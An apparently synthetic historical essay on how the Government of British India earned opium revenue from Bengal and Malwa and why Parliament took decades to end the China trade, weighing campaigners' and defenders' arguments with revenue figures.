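# Opium revenue in British India and the long delay in ending the opium trade with China

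## How the Government of India made money from opium

From the late eighteenth century until shortly before the First World War, the British rulers of India drew a large income from opium, a narcotic made from the dried sap of the poppy. Most of the opium went to China, where people smoked it. In the 1880s, Calcutta and Bombay shipped an average of more than 90,000 chests a year, or over 5,400 metric tons (Richards 2002, *Opium and the British Indian Empire*). Richards estimates that this would have supplied 13 to 14 million daily smokers in China and Southeast Asia, and that opium provided about 16% of the government's revenue.

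British campaigners attacked the opium trade in Parliament from the 1870s, but the government in India ended it only under agreements with China in 1907 and 1911. This is a well-documented case of a state slowly giving up revenue from a harmful product. Governments that earn money from artificial intelligence may one day be in the same position.

### Who governed India

The East India Company, a trading company, ruled British India until 1858. It had obtained the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa from the Mughal emperor in 1765, and its Governor-General ran its territories from Calcutta. The British Crown took over after the revolt of 1857. The Secretary of State for India, a cabinet minister who headed the India Office in London, now answered to Parliament for the rule of India. The Viceroy served under him and governed from Calcutta with a council. This administration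 was the Government of India, and the governors of the provinces answered to it.

A minister in London could give the Viceroy orders, but officials in Calcutta managed the opium business and sometimes acted before explaining why. In August 1882 a member of Parliament asked the Marquess of Hartington, then Secretary of State for India, why the Government of India had cut the duty on opium leaving Bombay by 50 rupees a chest. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Hartington replied that he had not yet received an explanation, but he offered a guess.

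Pressure from London sometimes reached the licensed shops that sold opium in India. In July 1890 the Society for the Suppression of the Opium Trade, founded in London by Quaker reformers in 1874 and soon known as the Anti-Opium Society, petitioned the Secretary of State to close India's licensed opium dens. In September 1891 the Viceroy, Lord Lansdowne, ordered every province to stop customers from consuming opium at licensed shops. He overruled several provincial governors who objected that smokers would simply move to private houses and clubs. A vote of the House of Commons had less force than such an order because it stated an opinion, and ministers had to decide whether to act on it.

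The princely states lay among the British provinces, and their rulers accepted British supremacy but kept their internal administration and taxes. The Government of India could bargain with these rulers and put heavy pressure on them. In 1878, for instance, it pressed the Nizam of Hyderabad into prohibiting poppy in his territory. But the government could not run farms in the princely states as it ran its own, so two very different opium systems developed side by side.

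### Bengal: the state as the only buyer

*Poor Man's Crop* (Cederlöf 2018) describes how a syndicate of merchants at Patna tied opium growers to itself with advance payments and fixed prices before the British took control of the trade in eastern India. In 1773 Warren Hastings, the East India Company's governor in Bengal, took over the monopoly for the Company, which left production to private contractors. The contractors adulterated the drug and bullied the growers, and in 1797 the Company replaced them with its own salaried agents. A regulation of 1799 outlawed private cultivation. The arrangement changed little over the next century.

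Two Opium Agents divided the poppy-growing country between them, one responsible for Bihar and the other for the Benares region further up the Ganges. Under them, a Sub-Deputy Agent looked after each district. At the start of the season, his office licensed cultivators to sow a stated area of poppy, and sowing without a licence was a crime. Each licensed cultivator received an interest-free cash advance against the coming crop. If the harvest fell short, the agency recovered the money.

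When the pods were ready, the growers scored them and scraped off the sap that seeped out. They could lawfully sell it to only one buyer, at a price the government had set beforehand. The raw opium then went to one of two large factories, at Patna and Ghazipur, where examiners tested it and workers mixed it to an even strength, shaped it into balls and left them to dry for some weeks. A chest held forty balls, each weighing about four pounds. In 1893 the Patna factory employed 4,000 people at busy times, in a town of 40,000. Rudyard Kipling, who visited Ghazipur in 1888, called it "an opium mint" (quoted by the historian Nic Allen in *Bengal Opium*, Engelsberg Ideas).

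The chests went from the factories to Calcutta, where the government sold them at regular auctions. Private merchants, British and Indian, bought them and shipped them east. The government's part in the business ended with the sale. Buyers in China prized the government's opium for its certified, consistent quality, and Malwa and Turkish opium never displaced it, though they were at times cheaper.

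According to Allen's figures, the Benares agency had 631,226 cultivators on 274,082 acres in 1879-80, and the Bihar agency had 713,192 on 288,178 acres. Together, the two agencies had more than 1.3 million growers, with an average of about 0.4 acres of poppy each.

The revenue depended on keeping other buyers away from the growers. In the 1820s Company officers searched the district of Rangpore, in north Bengal, and were astonished at how much illegal poppy they found. Cederlöf reports that illicit opium there gave a profit of 200 to 300%, against about 10% for a crop grown under licence, and that growers were unlikely to be caught. Policing was tighter by the end of the century. In 1893-94 the Opium Department prosecuted 2,216 people in the two agencies' territory, mostly for holding back part of their crop, and the courts acquitted 378. Frank Wright, the Opium Agent at Benares, complained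 that the police were harassing growers over a few grains that a cultivator's wife had kept as medicine. His superiors refused to restrain the police, saying that leniency in Bihar had cost a great deal of revenue.

### Whether peasants grew poppy willingly

Wright's complaint concerns what happened to people who had already sown. Historians disagree more sharply about why they sowed at all.

The fullest argument that the growers had little choice is in *The Peasant Production of Opium in Nineteenth-Century India* (2019) by Rolf Bauer, an economic historian at the University of Vienna. Bauer compared what the growers received with what they spent on rent, manure, irrigation and hired labour, and found that the price of raw opium did not cover the cost of growing it. "These peasants would have been much better without it," he said in an interview for the BBC's *How Britain's opium trade impoverished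 Indians*. He argues that debt and power kept them growing it. Households with no other cheap credit welcomed the advance, but it drew them into obligations that were hard to leave. Landowners made landless tenants grow the crop. Some 2,500 clerks in about a hundred offices monitored the fields, and the agency's Indian workers earned a commission on every measure of opium delivered from their area. Bauer also found cases in which peasants who refused faced kidnapping, arrest or threats to destroy their other crops.

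Allen takes the opposite view. The regulation that set up the agencies left everyone free to refuse to grow poppy, and he sees no evidence of systematic coercion. He points out that on better land poppy was often a second crop in the year, so an account that charges it the full cost of the land understates its return. He also shows that growers moved to indigo, cotton and sugarcane when opium prices were poor in the late 1850s. In 1879 the Agent in Bihar, A. Mangles, worried that sugar manufacturers were copying his system of advances and outbidding him. In the district of Ghazipur the area under poppy roughly halved between 1879 and 1900 as railways made bulkier crops worth growing. Allen draws here on earlier work by Richards, who thought poppy attracted peasants because it offered the security of a known price and cash in hand for four or five months of hard labour.

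The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Falling acreage shows that a district could turn to sugar when sugar paid better, but not who in the village made the decision, since a landlord who could order his tenants to plant poppy could also order them to plant cane. Mangles wrote that people grew opium "more for the sake of our advances than for the profits", which supports both Allen's point that they had a reason to sign and Bauer's that the crop itself paid badly. The evidence for poor returns and dependence on credit looks strong, but it is harder to establish how common outright force was among more than a million households.

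### Malwa: a toll on other people's opium

The Company had no such control over opium in western and central India. Princes ruled most of Malwa, and two families, Sindia and Holkar, held three-quarters of its land. In the early nineteenth century, Malwa opium sold at about half the price of Bengal opium and undercut it in China. The Company would not let traders export Malwa opium through Bombay, so they carried it by roundabout routes to Portuguese ports, especially Damao.

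The Company first tried to eliminate competition from Malwa opium by sending an agent to buy whatever he could find. When word spread that the British were buying everything, growers planted more than ever, and the surplus went to smugglers. In 1823 the Company offered the princes a share of its profits if they would restrict cultivation and confiscate unlicensed opium. The share proved illusory. The ruler of Kotah, for example, lost 60,000 rupees when the trade in his state died down. Resentment grew among rulers, merchants and cultivators until the Company dropped the scheme. According to Cederlöf, it did so more because it feared the political consequences than because of the cost.

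By 1830 the Company had settled for charging a toll on opium from the princely states. Private Indian traders advanced money to the peasants, bought their harvest, processed it and packed it, and the princes taxed the crop as they pleased. Before a consignment left the princely states, its owner paid a British agent a fee on each chest for a pass to ship it from Bombay. The government had no growers or factories of its own in western India, but it held the best port and could charge more as rival routes to the sea closed. It raised the fee from 125 to 200 rupees a chest in 1843, and by the late 1880s traders were paying 650.

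### What the government earned on a chest

The Malwa chest makes for the simpler account. The administration report of the Bombay Presidency, the British province on the west coast, gives an average price in Bombay of 1,323 rupees for a chest of one-year-old opium in 1888-89. The pass fee took 650 rupees of this, or 49%. The remaining 673 rupees had to pay the peasant, the prince, the carriers and the trader's interest and profit. Together with the Bombay Presidency's report for the year before, it gives this run of figures:

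| Year | Malwa chests brought to Bombay | Pass fees received (rupees) | Price of a one-year-old chest (rupees) | A 650-rupee fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886-87 | 39,454 | 25,708,550 | 1,158 | 56% |
| 1887-88 | 38,716 | 25,131,300 | 1,202 | 54% |
| 1888-89 | 31,617 | 20,567,800 | 1,323 | 49% |

In the last of these years, the price rose by a tenth, but the government's income fell by 18% because fewer chests passed through. The government charged a fixed fee per chest, so its income depended on the quantity of opium rather than the price in China.

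The government's profit on a Bengal chest has to be estimated. Richards puts the yearly opium revenue of the 1880s at 93.5 million rupees. Subtracting about 25 million for Malwa passes leaves 68.5 million, or about 1,300 rupees for each of the roughly 52,000 chests that did not come from Malwa. This is on the high side if the total also includes opium sold within India. For much of the 1880s the government paid growers about five rupees a seer (a little over two pounds), so the raw opium in a 160-pound chest cost it close to 400 rupees. That left around 900 rupees to cover factories, transport and salaries, with the rest as profit. The size of these expenses is uncertain, but they would have had to exceed 250 rupees a chest before a Bengal chest earned less than the 650 rupees of a Malwa pass.

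The price paid to Bengal growers did not move with the auction price, so the treasury gained the whole of any rise at auction and bore the whole of any fall. Hansard (1907) gives average auction prices per chest of 1,461 rupees in 1903-04, 1,587 in 1904-05 and 1,434 in 1905-06. After weak sales in March, the Government of India budgeted on 1,125 rupees for 1906-07, but chests fetched 1,382 over the first nine months, 257 more than forecast.

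### Opium sold inside India

The government also made money, though less than from exports, on excise opium, which was sold to consumers in India. They mostly swallowed it as pills or drank it in water. Under the Opium Act of 1878, nobody in British India could grow, make, move, sell or possess opium except as the government allowed. Each province sold licences for a limited number of shops, often by auction, and capped how much a customer could buy or hold. In 1893 there were 10,118 shops, about one for every 21,000 people, and legal sales for the year came to 27 grains a head, about a week's supply for a moderate user. At Bombay in 1888-89, about one chest of Malwa opium in twenty went to home consumption rather than export.

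Richards describes the policy as "maximum revenue from minimum consumption". Officials kept the price above the free-market level, but not so high that smugglers took over the trade. Reformers suspected officials of pushing sales to raise revenue. Richards thinks this charge is unfair and calls the policy humane. The low average consumption supports his view, although consumption varied widely between regions, and people in Assam bought 141 grains per head.

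Opium policy differed in Burma, which the British conquered in stages and governed as part of India. Burma's kings had forbidden opium to ethnic Burmans, but the British introduced licensed shops. In 1880 the departing Chief Commissioner, Charles Aitchison, reported that opium smoking was spreading among Burmans and causing misery and crime. His successor raised the price steeply and cut the number of shops from 68 to 28. Further pressure from the Anti-Opium Society and officials in Burma led to rules in 1893 that forbade Burmans to possess opium. Chinese residents and some hill peoples could still buy it, and the rules did not affect the export trade.

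### How the opium entered China

Smoking opium in pipes took hold in China in the middle of the eighteenth century, and by the 1820s it had spread to almost every rank of society. The Qing emperors banned the drug and its sale, without success. Merchants bought opium in Calcutta or Bombay and sold it on the Chinese coast to local traders, who smuggled it inland along the rivers. For decades, the rulers of British India openly auctioned a product whose main market was illegal. They had a motive besides revenue, because selling opium in China helped pay for the large amounts of Chinese tea that Britons drank.

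In the late 1830s the Qing government tried to stop the opium trade, and Britain sent ships and troops. The First Opium War (1839–1842) stopped the Chinese authorities from suppressing opium smuggling, but they still refused to legalize the trade. That refusal was among the causes of the Second Opium War (1856–1860), in which British and French forces occupied Beijing. After the war, China had to legalize opium imports.

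China could now tax the opium it had failed to keep out, so its government also had an income from the Indian trade. Besides the import duty, Chinese officials levied likin, a tax on goods in transit inside the country. In 1885 Britain and China agreed to combine the two into a single payment of 110 taels of silver per picul (about 133 pounds, or roughly one Malwa chest).

### Principal dates

- **1773:** Warren Hastings takes the Bengal opium monopoly for the East India Company.
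- **1797:** Salaried government agents replace the private contractors.
- **By 1830:** The Company gives up trying to control Malwa opium and charges a pass fee instead.
- **1839–1842:** First Opium War.
- **1856–1860:** Second Opium War, after which China admits opium legally.
- **1858:** The Crown takes over the government of India from the Company.
- **1874:** Quaker reformers found the Anti-Opium Society in London.
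- **1878:** The Opium Act brings all dealings in opium in British India under licence.
- **1885:** Britain and China fix duty and likin at 110 taels.
- **1891:** The House of Commons votes 160 to 130 for a motion that calls the opium revenue "morally indefensible".
- **1893–1895:** A Royal Commission inquires into opium in India and reports against prohibition.
- **1907:** Britain and China agree to run down the trade over ten years.
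- **1911:** A second agreement speeds up the reduction, and the Bihar agency closes.
- **1913:** The Government of India stops selling opium for the Chinese market.
- **1917:** The ten-year term set in 1907 runs out.

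## The case for ending the trade whatever it earned

Campaigners against the opium trade knew that ending it would cost money, but they held that the trade was wrong and that no income could justify continuing it. When Mark Stewart, a Scottish member of Parliament, raised the question in the House of Commons in 1875, he said that what was morally wrong could never be politically right.

### The Anti-Opium Society and its early motions

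In 1874 some Quaker businessmen offered a £200 prize for the best essay on the opium trade. The winner, a clergyman named Frederick Storrs-Turner, proposed a society to oppose the trade, and the Anti-Opium Society began work that November with him as its secretary. Edward Pease, a Quaker industrialist, provided the money to start it. His brother Joseph, a Liberal member of Parliament, later became its president and spoke for it in the Commons for years.

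Much of the society's evidence came from missionaries in China, who resented that Chinese people associated Christianity with opium. One missionary told Joseph Pease that placards in an inland city had blamed men like him for bringing both. Richards describes how Methodists, Baptists, Presbyterians and other nonconformist churches took up the cause and sent mass petitions to Parliament. Three archbishops, twelve bishops and 60 members of Parliament signed a memorial in 1883.

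Petitions did not win votes in the Commons. In 1875 Stewart asked only that ministers consider gradually withdrawing from growing and making opium, and his motion lost by 57 votes to 94, according to Hansard. In 1883 Pease asked Britain to treat China as an independent state with the right to set its own import duties. The motion of 1886 opposed the Bengal revenue but not the pass fees on Malwa opium. Another motion followed in 1889. Richards counts five defeats between 1875 and 1889, but there was no vote in 1880, because the rules of the House kept Pease from moving his motion and he could only give a speech.

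That speech, in Hansard's *The Opium Trade Observations*, contains some of the campaign's best evidence, because much of it came from the government's own officials, who had no wish to embarrass it. Cecil Beadon, a former senior official in Bengal, had told a parliamentary committee that the area under poppy was "limited according to the financial needs of the Government". In April 1869 the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal received a telegram from Simla, the government's summer capital, urging him to extend the next season's crop as far as he possibly could. This evidence shows that the government planted more poppy when it needed more money. By 1891 the charge was harder to press, since ministers could say that they had cut the poppy area by a fifth in five years.

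### Pease's argument in 1891

On 10 April 1891 Pease asked the Commons to declare the system behind the opium revenue "morally indefensible". He wanted the Government of India to stop licensing poppy and opium sales except for medicine, and to stop Malwa opium from crossing British territory. Stewart seconded him and admitted that this was far more drastic than his own motion of 1875. The whole debate is in Hansard's *The Indian Opium Traffic*.

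Pease first argued that the British could not treat opium as Calcutta's affair, because Britain appointed the Government of India and made the laws it worked under. That government licensed the land, paid the growers in advance, and manufactured and sold the opium, rather than merely taxing it. Placards along the railway from Bombay to Baroda showed travellers, in three languages, where to buy the drug. Pease asked members to imagine the outcry if the House owned every whisky distillery in Britain and advertised the product.

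The whisky comparison is an answer to the usual defence that Britain also taxed drink at home. It is strong against the Bengal system but weaker against Malwa opium, on which the government only charged a toll. Pease thought the Malwa fee less immoral, but he now included it because he had found the two systems too closely connected to treat separately.

Pease next argued that Britain already treated opium as a poison. Under a law of 1868, only registered chemists could sell it there, and every bottle or box had to be labelled "Poison". He then read out testimony on what the drug did to people in China. His best witness was Sir Thomas Wade, a former British minister in Peking with no missionary cause to defend, who thought the habit "many times more pernicious, nationally speaking" than gin and whisky drinking in Britain. Most of the other witnesses were missionaries, several of them doctors,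 who were more likely to meet the smokers opium had badly harmed. Their reports are good evidence that opium ruined many people, but they cannot show what proportion of smokers it ruined.

By 1891 China grew most of the opium it smoked, and Pease did not claim that Chinese smokers would give up the drug if India stopped selling it. He said that Britain "ought to have clean hands" whatever China did. To those who argued that someone else would supply the opium, he quoted Jonathan Dymond, a Quaker writer on ethics, who wrote that the same reasoning would justify robbing a traveller because you knew another robber was waiting at the next turning.

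The rest of Pease's case depends on this step. If taking part in the harm is wrong in itself, evidence that the Chinese would smoke just as much without Indian opium does not refute him. But he also could not promise that giving up the revenue would help a single smoker, and Richard Temple, a retired Indian official, emphasized this in his reply.

Pease also argued that Britain had kept China from dealing with opium as it wished. In 1876 Wade had signed a convention at the port of Chefoo under which customs officers would hold imported opium until it was sold. The importer would then pay them the import duty, and the buyer would pay the likin. This would have made smuggling much harder and let China raise the tax as high as it liked. Britain adopted the parts of the convention that suited its trade but did not ratify the opium article until 1885. In 1879 Lord Salisbury, the Foreign Secretary,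 told the House of Lords that the article would in practice "neutralize the policy" Britain had followed on the drug. Because he was the minister responsible, his statement is strong evidence that Britain was still putting pressure on China long after the wars had ended. It is weaker evidence for 1891, when Sir James Fergusson, replying for the government, told the Commons that Britain would not spend a pound on powder and shot to make China take opium.

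Pease admitted that the money was the hardest part of his subject. In 1880-81 opium had brought in 84.5 million rupees, worth more than £7 million. The latest estimate was 53 million rupees, or about £4 million. He took off £500,000 because the government had been supplementing its income by selling opium from its reserve stock. That left £3.5 million "at the very outside", and he thought the true figure was lower once the government counted interest on its advances to growers.

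Fergusson correctly objected that India collected and spent its revenue in rupees, so the fall of the rupee against the pound did not make the gap in its budget any smaller. Pease's figure in pounds understated the loss to India, though it was a fair guide to what it would cost Britain to cover that loss.

Pease also called the revenue "doomed", because Chinese growers were taking over the market. The government had already coped with a fall from £7 million to £4 million, and it could replace the rest by spending less on its army. Military spending had grown from 130 million rupees in 1881-82 to 200 million in 1888-89. This increase was larger than the entire net revenue from opium, so reversing it would in principle have covered the loss. But Pease did not say which troops India could do without, and ministers wanted to spend more on defending the frontier.

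His argument that Britain would gain by ending the trade was less convincing. British trade with Japan, which barred opium, had grown from £1.2 million in 1868 to £4 million in 1889, while trade with China had shrunk. But Japan was rebuilding its whole economy in those years, so the difference cannot be attributed to opium.

### Chinese and Indian critics

Chinese officials had been making a similar case for decades, and Stewart read some of it to the Commons in 1875. An imperial edict of 1830 compared the damage from opium to that of a great fire. A councillor whom Hansard calls Choo-Tsun thought the loss of money was the lesser harm, because a country could replace lost property but not repair a corrupted people.

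In 1839 the emperor's commissioner, Lin Zexu, arrived at Canton and demanded all the opium on the foreign ships there. His boats surrounded the ships until the merchants gave up 20,283 chests, worth between £2 million and £3 million. Lin had his men destroy the opium by mixing it with lime, oil and sea water. Stewart pointed out that the emperor could have sold it and kept the proceeds. Lin also drafted a letter to Queen Victoria, asking how a country that forbade opium at home, as he believed Britain did, could send it to others.

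In 1869 the Chinese government proposed to Britain that both countries prohibit poppy growing. In a dispatch to Sir Rutherford Alcock, then British minister in Peking, it contrasted the tea and silk that China sold to Britain with the "pestilent opium" that came back. It said it could hardly believe that Britain would earn China's hatred for the sake of "a little revenue". Alcock took the dispatch to Calcutta, where he told the Viceroy's council that he thought Chinese abhorrence of opium was genuine. He thought that if India stopped, China could suppress its own crop everywhere except in the remote province of Yunnan.

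Nothing came of the proposal, and the two governments did not agree to reduce the trade together until 38 years later. The delay may have lost a real chance to end the trade. By 1881, according to a dispatch that Fergusson read to the Commons, Chinese ministers were telling Wade that the habit was too well established for officials to stop, and that they had no present plans to abolish the trade.

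Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian critic of the trade and a Bombay economist who won a seat in the Commons in 1892, tied opium to his wider complaint that Britain drained wealth from India every year. In his account, India could not meet the drain out of its own production, so Britain made China help pay for it by selling opium there. He thought the trade was a sin on England's part and a curse on India, which had to serve as the instrument.

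In January 1879 many people in Burma petitioned the Chief Commissioner against the sale of opium there. If the government needed the money, they wrote, it should "double the capitation tax", the annual tax on each person or household, rather than spread a vice that turned sons into thieves. But they were complaining about shops in their own towns, and it was harder to ask Indians to pay more tax so that people in China would have less opium. Richards reports that most leaders of the Indian National Congress, the young nationalist movement, were uneasy about the trade but sided with the government against abolishing it. In May 1895 the *Hindu*, a Madras newspaper, wrote that opium was perhaps a great evil but that "national bankruptcy" was a greater one.

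### The vote of 160 to 130

Pease won a majority in April 1891, but the Commons never finished voting on his resolution. He had proposed it as an amendment to replace the wording of a formal motion that the Speaker leave the chair. At 12.40 in the morning, members voted by 160 to 130 to strike out the original words. Pease's words replaced them, but the House still had to vote on whether it agreed with the new wording.

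Before that could happen, at 12.56, Sir Robert Fowler, the member for the City of London, moved to add to the resolution a promise that the House would "take steps to reimburse the deficiency" to the Government of India. An Irish member, T. M. Healy, rose at 12.59 and was still remarking on how briefly Fowler had spoken when the Speaker closed the sitting at one o'clock.

Fowler was probably not trying to wreck the motion. He was a relative and supporter of Pease, and he had spoken against the opium revenue in the Commons as early as 1869. His addition had been on the order paper before the debate began.

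According to Hansard, the Speaker explained the following Monday that the House had "passed no definite decision" on either the resolution or Fowler's addition. W. H. Smith, who led the government in the Commons, said ministers would therefore send no instructions to India. He later said he could find no time to resume the debate. According to Hansard's *The Opium Debate*, he added that the Government of India was responsible for its own finances and did not answer to the House. This contradicted Pease's first premise, that the responsibility was British.

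Pease did not press the matter. He said he was content for now with the government's assurance that it would keep reducing the area planted with poppy.

A telegram in the New Zealand Herald's *The Opium Trade* of 13 April reported that the motion had passed "in a thin house". Fewer than half of all members had voted. The Spectator wrote that the vote, if obeyed, would bankrupt the Indian government for a time. Campaigners still treated it as a victory, and in 1893 one of them called it "a very important turning point".

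### Who would pay

Fowler's addition addressed the weakest point in the campaigners' case. In 1875 Lord George Hamilton, a junior minister for India, had asked why Indians who did not smoke opium should pay more tax so that Britain could give up the revenue. W. H. Smith made the same objection in 1891, saying that people had a duty to consider the cost of doing right when it fell on others, though they were free to ignore it if they bore it themselves.

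Pease's own argument contained an answer to this. If Britain was guilty, it should also pay. A member named Noel had said much the same in 1875. He agreed that India should not have to pay for English whims, but said that an English whim, in the interest of an English company, had set India to selling opium. Pease accepted the principle in 1891, but he thought Fowler's wording too broad and proposed yearly grants to match whatever deficit India then faced.

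Samuel Smith, the member for Flintshire, argued that Britain could easily afford the grant. He put its yearly cost at £4 million, about a third of 1% of Britain's annual income, which he put at £1,250 million. An opponent, Dr Robert Farquharson, estimated the cost at twopence in the pound on income tax. J. M. Maclean, the member for Oldham, called Fowler's proposal an "unjust and intolerable burden on the English taxpayer".

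The government said that the House must promise the money before it condemned the trade. Pease offered to add a promise to his resolution, but later learned that the rules might not have allowed it. A grant of public money needed the Crown's approval, which meant the approval of ministers, so Fowler's addition was perhaps out of order. W. H. Smith was asking private members for a pledge that probably only his own government could propose, and it never did.

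Pease and Samuel Smith pointed out that Britain had paid for a moral reform before. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners. Smith argued that Britain had managed this when it was much poorer.

The sums Smith compared were less alike than he suggested. The £20 million was a single payment, while India would lose its opium income every year. If Britain gave India £4 million a year, it would spend as much in five years. Smith thought India would need help for only a few years, but nobody could be sure of that.

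A grant to India to replace its opium revenue had a better moral claim than the £20 million Parliament paid to slave owners. That money went to people for giving up others they had held as property, and the freed people got nothing. A grant to India would have spared poor taxpayers who had never chosen to sell opium. But the slave owners had seats and allies in Parliament and could delay abolition until they were paid. Indian taxpayers had no vote there, so ministers could refuse the grant without losing any support.

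The British people who signed petitions against opium paid no Indian taxes, and the 160 members who voted with Pease did not have to say whether they would tax their own constituents. It is unknown how many would have. This does not make the trade more defensible, but it let officials in India oppose the reform as protectors of the Indian poor. In 1893 the campaigners wrote British help into a new motion, but Gladstone's government replaced it with one on whether the people of India would be willing to pay.

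## The case for keeping the trade

Sir Richard Temple, the retired Indian official who answered Pease in the Commons in April 1891, agreed with him that if the opium system was wrong, Britain should give up the revenue, whatever happened to India's budget and its taxpayers. But he thought the system was as defensible as England's own taxes on drink. His speech, in Hansard, is the fullest defence of the trade in that debate. Other members and officials in India made other arguments for it.

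### The comparison with alcohol

Temple argued that opium, like spirits, was harmless in moderation and harmful in excess. He considered spirits worse, because they made people violent and opium made them quiet. Yet every civilised country in Europe taxed spirits. "If it be righteous to draw taxes from a gin-palace", he said, it was equally righteous to draw them from an opium den.

Sir James Fergusson, speaking for the government, defended the trade as a matter of policy. He argued that a state could forbid an intoxicant, leave it alone or regulate it. Britain and India both chose to regulate, and they set the tax as high as they could without tempting people to smuggle.

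Fergusson then weakened his own comparison. Pease had asked members to imagine the House running the whisky trade. Fergusson replied that this would be the Gothenburg system, a Swedish scheme that took the sale of spirits out of private hands. He said he would not like the state to sell such a thing in Britain or in India, partly because it would demoralise the public service. But the Government of India had been making and selling opium in Bengal for almost a century, so his objection applied to the Bengal monopoly, though not to the fee on Malwa opium.

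Temple defended the monopoly by arguing that if private makers produced opium in Bengal, as they did in Malwa, the local people would get hold of it. Officials therefore watched every stage of production and made sure that the drug went to China. Hansard records "ironical cheers" at this point, since Temple had just told the House that opium was harmless in moderation. He replied that the people of Bengal already had spirits and did not need a second intoxicant. That is a fair reason for caution, but it applied equally to the Chinese, who also had alcohol.

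### How much harm opium did

The comparison with gin depends on how harmful opium was, and both sides relied heavily on anecdotes. Pease read out a letter in which the poet Coleridge blamed opium for his lies and his cruelty to his children. Temple answered that Coleridge was lucky not to have taken to spirits. Dr Farquharson described a woman who took 200 or 300 grains of opium a day (roughly 13 to 19 grams), worked hard and died at 90. Kitson, a literary scholar, notes that campaigners and defenders of the trade both used Thomas De Quincey, who had described his own opium habit in the *London Magazine* seventy years earlier.

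Better evidence came from Sir William Roberts, a Manchester physician who sat on the Royal Commission of 1893. Richards finds his report on opium in India rigorous and persuasive. Roberts used records that doctors had kept on several thousand users, 4,409 of them in Jaipur. About a fifth of users took only 2 to 5 grains a day, and a tenth took more than 40. New users raised their dose until they reached a level they could tolerate, and many then kept to it for life. Post-mortem examinations showed no disease caused by opium. A Calcutta doctor had studied 215 long-term users, 76 of them over sixty, and judged them as healthy as their neighbours. Roberts himself examined twenty Indian soldiers and could not tell which ten of them took opium.

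These findings are less reassuring than they look. A study of people who have taken a drug for decades leaves out anyone the drug killed early. The ten soldiers were fit enough to serve and took only 4 to 8 grains a day. Roberts also collected reports from prison doctors on users who lost their supply. These users suffered from diarrhoea, aching bones and sleeplessness for up to two weeks, which he thought was much worse than going without alcohol or tobacco. Even a healthy moderate user might therefore find it very hard to stop.

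Most doctors in India nevertheless agreed with Temple. In 1893 the *British Medical Journal* published the views of a hundred British physicians who practised there. Nearly all said that opium did not harm Indians physically or morally, and all said that alcohol was far worse. Missionaries disagreed, and J. M. Thoburn, a Methodist bishop who spoke for eighty of them, said that at least half of all users took opium to excess.

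The larger problem is that this evidence came from India, where most users swallowed the drug. In the 1895 debate recorded in Hansard, a critic of the Royal Commission said that 90% of the revenue came from China and the Straits Settlements, the British colonies around Singapore. People there smoked opium, a habit that Indians generally looked down on. Farquharson thought smoking was milder than eating because the heat did not carry morphia, the active ingredient, into the smoke. But he had just said that a whiff or two gave the smoker pleasure and sent him to sleep, so smokers were evidently inhaling some active substance.

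The evidence for China is thinner, and historians are divided. Herbert Giles, a British consular official in China, wrote in *Opium Smoking* that moderate smoking was not dangerous and that moderation was as common there as in England. Richard Newman, a historian of India, accepted in a 1995 article that opium reduced some smokers to a pitiable state, but thought it rarely damaged the health of the majority or shortened their lives. Frank Dikötter, a historian of China, argues in *The Myth of Opium* that very few users were compulsive addicts. He is disputing an older view, and cites as an example John Fairbank, an American historian who regarded the trade as an international crime. Carl Trocki described the trade as an evil cartel that enslaved millions. Glen (2018), in *What attitudes about opium were driving the Government of India's policies*, objects that Trocki's account reduces everything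 officials did to a hunger for revenue.

The trade's defenders gave inconsistent figures for China. Temple said that no more than one man in 150 obtained opium. Farquharson cited Sir Robert Hart, the head of the Chinese customs service, who put smokers at 1% of the population. If China had about 400 million people, Temple's figure meant fewer than 3 million smokers. Temple also said that Indian opium was only a quarter of what China consumed. Pease put Indian imports at 80,000 chests a year, so total consumption would have been about 320,000 chests. Each of Temple's smokers would then have needed around 300 grains a day, the same amount as the old woman Farquharson mentioned.

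Some opium goes to waste when people prepare and smoke it, but not enough to explain such a large dose. Either Chinese farmers grew much less opium than Temple believed, or far more people smoked it. Richards's estimate of how many people the Indian exports could supply implies about 17 grains a day for each smoker. At that rate, 320,000 chests would have supplied nearly 50 million people.

Newman and Dikötter argue mainly that most smokers came to little harm, and they may well be right. But if China had 50 million smokers and a tenth were heavy users, as in Roberts's figures for India, there were still about 5 million heavy users. This number is only an illustration, because nobody made a reliable count and Indian opium eaters may be a poor guide to Chinese smokers. Still, the campaigners could have exaggerated the danger to an ordinary smoker and been right that opium ruined a great many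 people.

### China would grow its own

Temple compared Indian opium in China to champagne among French wines, because it was a superior product with a small share of the market. The Chinese crop was growing and getting better, and he was sure it would replace any opium India stopped supplying.

Fergusson supported his case with a dispatch of 1881, which he read to the House. According to the dispatch, Wade had asked the Chinese ministers whether it would help if India sent a little less opium every year. They replied that as long as the habit lasted, people would get the drug from India or elsewhere, and that any serious attempt to stop it must begin with the people. Sending less, they said, would cut China's revenue without addressing the root of the problem. This was a strong reply to campaigners who hoped to rescue China from Indian opium, but not to Pease's appeal for Britain to keep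 its own hands clean.

Temple went further and argued that ending Indian exports would make the Chinese smoke more. India and China both taxed Indian opium, so smokers who lost it would turn to a cheaper drug. This does not follow, because they could already buy Chinese opium. Without the Indian supply, more people would have competed for the Chinese crop, and its price would have risen until farmers planted more. Consumption would probably have fallen somewhat, at least for a few years. The substitution argument gives good reason to expect a small benefit from ending exports, but not to expect harm.

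Temple had used the argument before for a different purpose, to support growing more poppy. Hansard's report of the 1886 debate quotes a minute he wrote in April 1869, when he was a senior official in India. He wanted to expand cultivation because otherwise "the Chinese will do it for themselves", and he thought it better for them to have India's good opium than their own mediocre kind. The same reasoning would have justified any quantity of Indian opium.

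The argument also assumed that China would go on growing poppy whatever India did, although China offered that same year to ban the crop if Britain did the same. It was a case only against India stopping alone, and had much less force against a joint agreement to stop, which the British and Chinese governments finally made in 1907.

### China's freedom to refuse

The campaigners often said that Britain had forced opium on China. Fergusson denied this and read out an account by H. N. Lay, who had been Chinese secretary to the British envoy Lord Elgin in 1858. Lay said that neither side had mentioned opium in the treaty negotiations at Tientsin. When he drafted the list of import duties, he asked the Chinese officials what they wanted to do about opium. They told him they had decided to include it as "foreign medicine", and he urged them to keep the duty moderate.

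Fergusson added that China was now free to raise the duty as high as it liked or to shut Indian opium out, and he promised Britain would not fight to stop it. Temple concluded that if opium poisoned China, "she poisons herself".

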